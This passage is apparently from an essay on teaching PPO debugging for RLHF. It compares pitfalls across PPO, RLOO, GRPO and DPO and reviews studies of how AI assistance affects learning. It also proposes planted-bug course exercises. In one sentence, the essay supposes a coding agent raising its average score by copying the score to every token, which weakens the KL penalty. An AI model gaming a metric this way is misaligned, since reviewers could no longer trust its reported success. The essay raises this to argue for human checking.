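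Some of the difficulty of debugging PPO teaches nothing lasting. Rahtz lost several hours to mismatched versions of CUDA, the software that runs programs on graphics cards. A student who spends an evening finding out that `generate` ignores a setting passed as `None` has learned only how a particular version of a library behaves.

### Which pitfalls carry over to newer methods

The value of debugging PPO also depends on how much of PPO remains in the methods that have largely replaced it. RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model and, as Lambert shows in code, give every token in a response the same advantage. DPO uses neither a value model nor sampling.

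| Pitfall in PPO | In RLOO and GRPO | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities off by one token, wrong positions, missing masks | Same | Same |
| Padding and EOS sharing an ID | Same | Same |
| Temperature, top-k or a separate engine changing the sampling distribution | Same | Gone |
| Stale log-probabilities in the policy ratio | Same, if the program uses the ratio | Gone |
| KL penalty with the wrong sign or estimator | Same, though GRPO puts the penalty in the loss | No separate penalty, but swapping policy and reference reverses the training |
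| Batch normalization changing the effective $\beta$ | Occurs within each group of responses in GRPO | Gone |
| Score copied to every token | Copying the advantage to every token is correct | Gone |
| Value head, value targets, value clipping and GAE | Gone | Gone |

Nearly everything about handling text and its probabilities carries over to RLOO and GRPO, but little about the value head does. However, VAPO and S3AC, both from the past two years, still train a value model for mathematics problems.

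The newer methods also have silent bugs of their own. RLOO code typically reshapes a flat list of scores into one row per prompt, which works only if all responses to the same prompt are next to each other in the list. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and the program stores the responses alternately:

| | Easy prompt, response 1 | Easy prompt, response 2 | Hard prompt, response 1 | Hard prompt, response 2 |
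|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, grouped correctly | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, grouped wrongly | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The faulty program reinforces both responses to the easy prompt and discourages both responses to the hard one. Its advantages still average zero, and the bug has no effect when there is only one prompt, as in the movie exercise.

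Knowing PPO's particular bugs wouldn't help here, but knowing how to test for them might. The earlier PPO test, which gives every response the same score, would miss the faulty grouping because the advantages are zero with either grouping. Giving each prompt a different constant score, such as 1 for the easy prompt and 0 for the hard one, would reveal it, because the correct advantages are all zero and the faulty ones are 1 and −1. A student who can adapt the test in this way has learned a skill that applies beyond PPO.

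University assignments let students practice different parts of PPO. In Stanford's *CS224R Spring 2026 Homework 2* (2026), students write the GAE function and PPO's clipped loss for a simulated robot that must pick up a hammer and hit a nail. The assignment provides the rest of the PPO agent, including a KL penalty toward a frozen copy of the pretrained policy. The robot must reach a success rate of at least 25% within a million steps. The assignment prohibits AI-written code so that students gain a deeper understanding.

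The homework gives practice in GAE, which GRPO does not use, but not in padding, EOS tokens or sampling from a language model. In 2025, students in CS336, another Stanford course, implemented GRPO for math problems as part of building language models from scratch. GRPO is the better choice for someone who wants to work on language models, because implementing it teaches the parts still in use and there are fewer places to get stuck. PPO makes more sense for students who also care about robotics or expect to train value models.

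### An experiment on AI help and learning

A student can now give an AI assistant the code and the graphs and ask what is wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how such help affects learning. The research began in a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. The participants were 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Afterward, all 52 took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, code reading and concepts.

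Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is about 0.74 standard deviations and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI ran into more errors and learned from resolving them. The argument for debugging PPO by hand is almost the same, but the experiment supports it only modestly. The comparison of question types wasn't planned, and the researchers randomized access to AI, not the number of errors people encountered.

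Syntax hints can remove some of the wasted effort. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, only 60% of those without AI finished both tasks, partly because several struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study, and 22 of the 26 people without AI finished. That group still learned more than the AI group. The gap was smaller than in the pilot (0.74 against 1.7 standard deviations), but a figure from 20 people is too noisy to show that the hints caused the change.

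Screen recordings also let Shen and Tamkin sort the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted the result | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
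| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. A frustrated PPO student is likely to use an assistant the same way, pasting in a graph, applying the suggested fix, rerunning the program and pasting in the next graph. People who asked only conceptual questions fixed their own errors and did about as well as the group without AI. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have needed more fixes.

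The quiz came right after the task, so it did not measure skill months later. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which edit the code themselves and require less thought from the user.

### What later experiments found

No exact replication seems to have appeared, but Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent in a similar way in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game related to tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Because both groups had some AI help, the experiment can't show how either tool compares with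 working alone.

Students with more web-programming knowledge wrote better programs when they used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent, although even then they understood their code better. A teacher therefore can't learn much from a working PPO program about a student who had an agent, and has to ask about the code.

Evidence from outside programming is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was later removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. But the rule for excluding participants may have kept more low-skilled people in the AI group. With a fairer rule, the scores were 71% and 77%, a smaller but more credible gap.

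*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the second difference could be chance (p = 0.068). Across 14 other experiments, the average effect of AI on learning was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations.

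How people use AI explains part of the disagreement. In the fraction experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI, while people who asked for answers did worse. In the essay experiment, students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. These patterns could reflect who chose which approach, but Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners toward using the same tool more actively. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

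The task probably matters too. An assistant can supply the facts and explanations that a student learning about gene editing mostly needs, but a student learning to debug needs practice finding faults, and doesn't get it if the assistant finds them. On that reasoning, the Trio experiment is a better guide to debugging PPO than the essay experiment, even though it is much smaller.

### When an agent can do the debugging

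It is less clear why people should practice debugging if agents can find the faults themselves. Coding agents can already reproduce published research. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave the coding agent Codex instructions for replicating papers and released the workspaces from twelve case studies. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports much higher success rates than earlier tests. In PaperBench, one of those earlier tests, the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine learning papers from 2024, compared with 41% for human experts.

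Replicating a paper is closer to Rahtz's eight-month project than to finding one bug, so these results suggest that agents can take over much of such work. The results don't measure how often an agent finds a planted fault in an RLHF program, or how well it trains a small language model with PPO. A teacher could find out in an afternoon by giving an agent the same broken programs that students get.

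Agents may have automated this skill, which would make months of debugging by hand poor preparation for the job now. This is hard to dispute for known types of bug, because the tests for the policy ratio, padding and constant scores are easy to describe and an agent can write and run them in minutes.

Alternatively, people may need this judgment more than before, because someone has to decide whether the agent's work is right. An agent told to raise the average score could succeed by copying the score to every token, which weakens the KL penalty. Whoever reviews that result has to know that a rising score doesn't show the work is right.

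*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment that reports higher performance but lower retention among programming students who used AI, gives an example of such checking. The researchers had the coding agent Claude Code write their statistics program, then tested the code and compared its results with those of SPSS, a separate statistics package. Comparing a new PPO program with a reference uses the same method. The researchers, not the agent, decided what would count as evidence that the statistics program was correct.

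The second reading is a good argument for learning to check results, but a weak one for spending months on PPO. Balepur and colleagues found that background knowledge strongly predicted how well people understood an agent's code. People can acquire that knowledge in many ways. PPO debugging is best justified as short, guided practice spent mostly on finding the fault.

### Course designs that keep the useful part

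Planting bugs in working code avoids most of the wasted effort, because students don't have to write the program first and the teacher knows what the bug is. Pădurean and colleagues tried this with 917 students in an introductory C programming course. Students described a program in words, and an AI model wrote it. Whenever the code passed the hidden tests, the system replaced it with a version that still ran but contained a small bug.

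Students were more likely to edit the code directly when the bug was planted than when the AI's code had failed on its own, and their next attempt succeeded more often. This is partly because the planted bugs were small faults in otherwise correct code. The study didn't test whether students were better at debugging afterward.

The C students also saw a failing test, so they knew that something was wrong. A PPO student usually gets no such warning. A PPO version of the exercise should leave out the failing test and include some programs without a bug, so that students also practice deciding whether to trust a program.

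Written predictions make each run more informative. Before starting a run, Rahtz asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, named the likely reason, fixed it and asked again. A teacher can have students rank the possible causes of a problem and write down what result they would expect from the next test if each were true. This gives the teacher a record of the student's reasoning to grade, which an agent's finished code wouldn't provide.

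Limits on time and AI use keep students from getting stuck for weeks or leaving the search for bugs to AI. In the master's-level machine learning labs described in *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), 16 students used a built-in AI coach with a limit of 25 hints and 15 minutes per session. They also had to label AI-written code and write a short reflection at the end. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (2026) describes a looser format where students had 60 minutes to find and fix planted bugs in a larger project and could use AI throughout.

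Another option is to give students AI help only after they have explained what they intend to do. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarizes an experiment that tested this with three groups of 26 students. On a later maintenance task without AI, 18 students succeeded in the group that had never had AI, 16 in the group that had to explain first, and 6 in the group with unrestricted AI.

Students should get the reference solution, but only after a serious attempt. In its planted-bug exercise, OpenAI tells students not to look at the correct code, then gives a hint and links to a solution. In productive failure, the explanation also follows the attempt.

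Together, these elements make a one-day exercise. The teacher prepares six copies of a small GPT-2 program. Two are correct, and the other four each have one fault that also matters for GRPO: a missing shift in the log-probabilities, top-k sampling left on, missing position IDs, or a KL penalty with the wrong sign. For each copy, students spend 10 minutes reading the code and logs and ranking the possible causes, 30 minutes running tests that take less than five minutes each, and 5 minutes on the solution. They may ask an AI conceptual questions from the start, but may give it the code only after writing down their ranking, and must then judge whether its diagnosis is right. The six copies take four and a half hours.

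Researchers could use the same materials to run the missing experiment. One group would do this exercise, and another would spend equal time writing PPO from scratch. A month later, both groups would get an unfamiliar GRPO program that may or may not contain a bug. The researchers would count how many runs each person needed to find the bug, and how many people called a correct program broken or a broken one correct.
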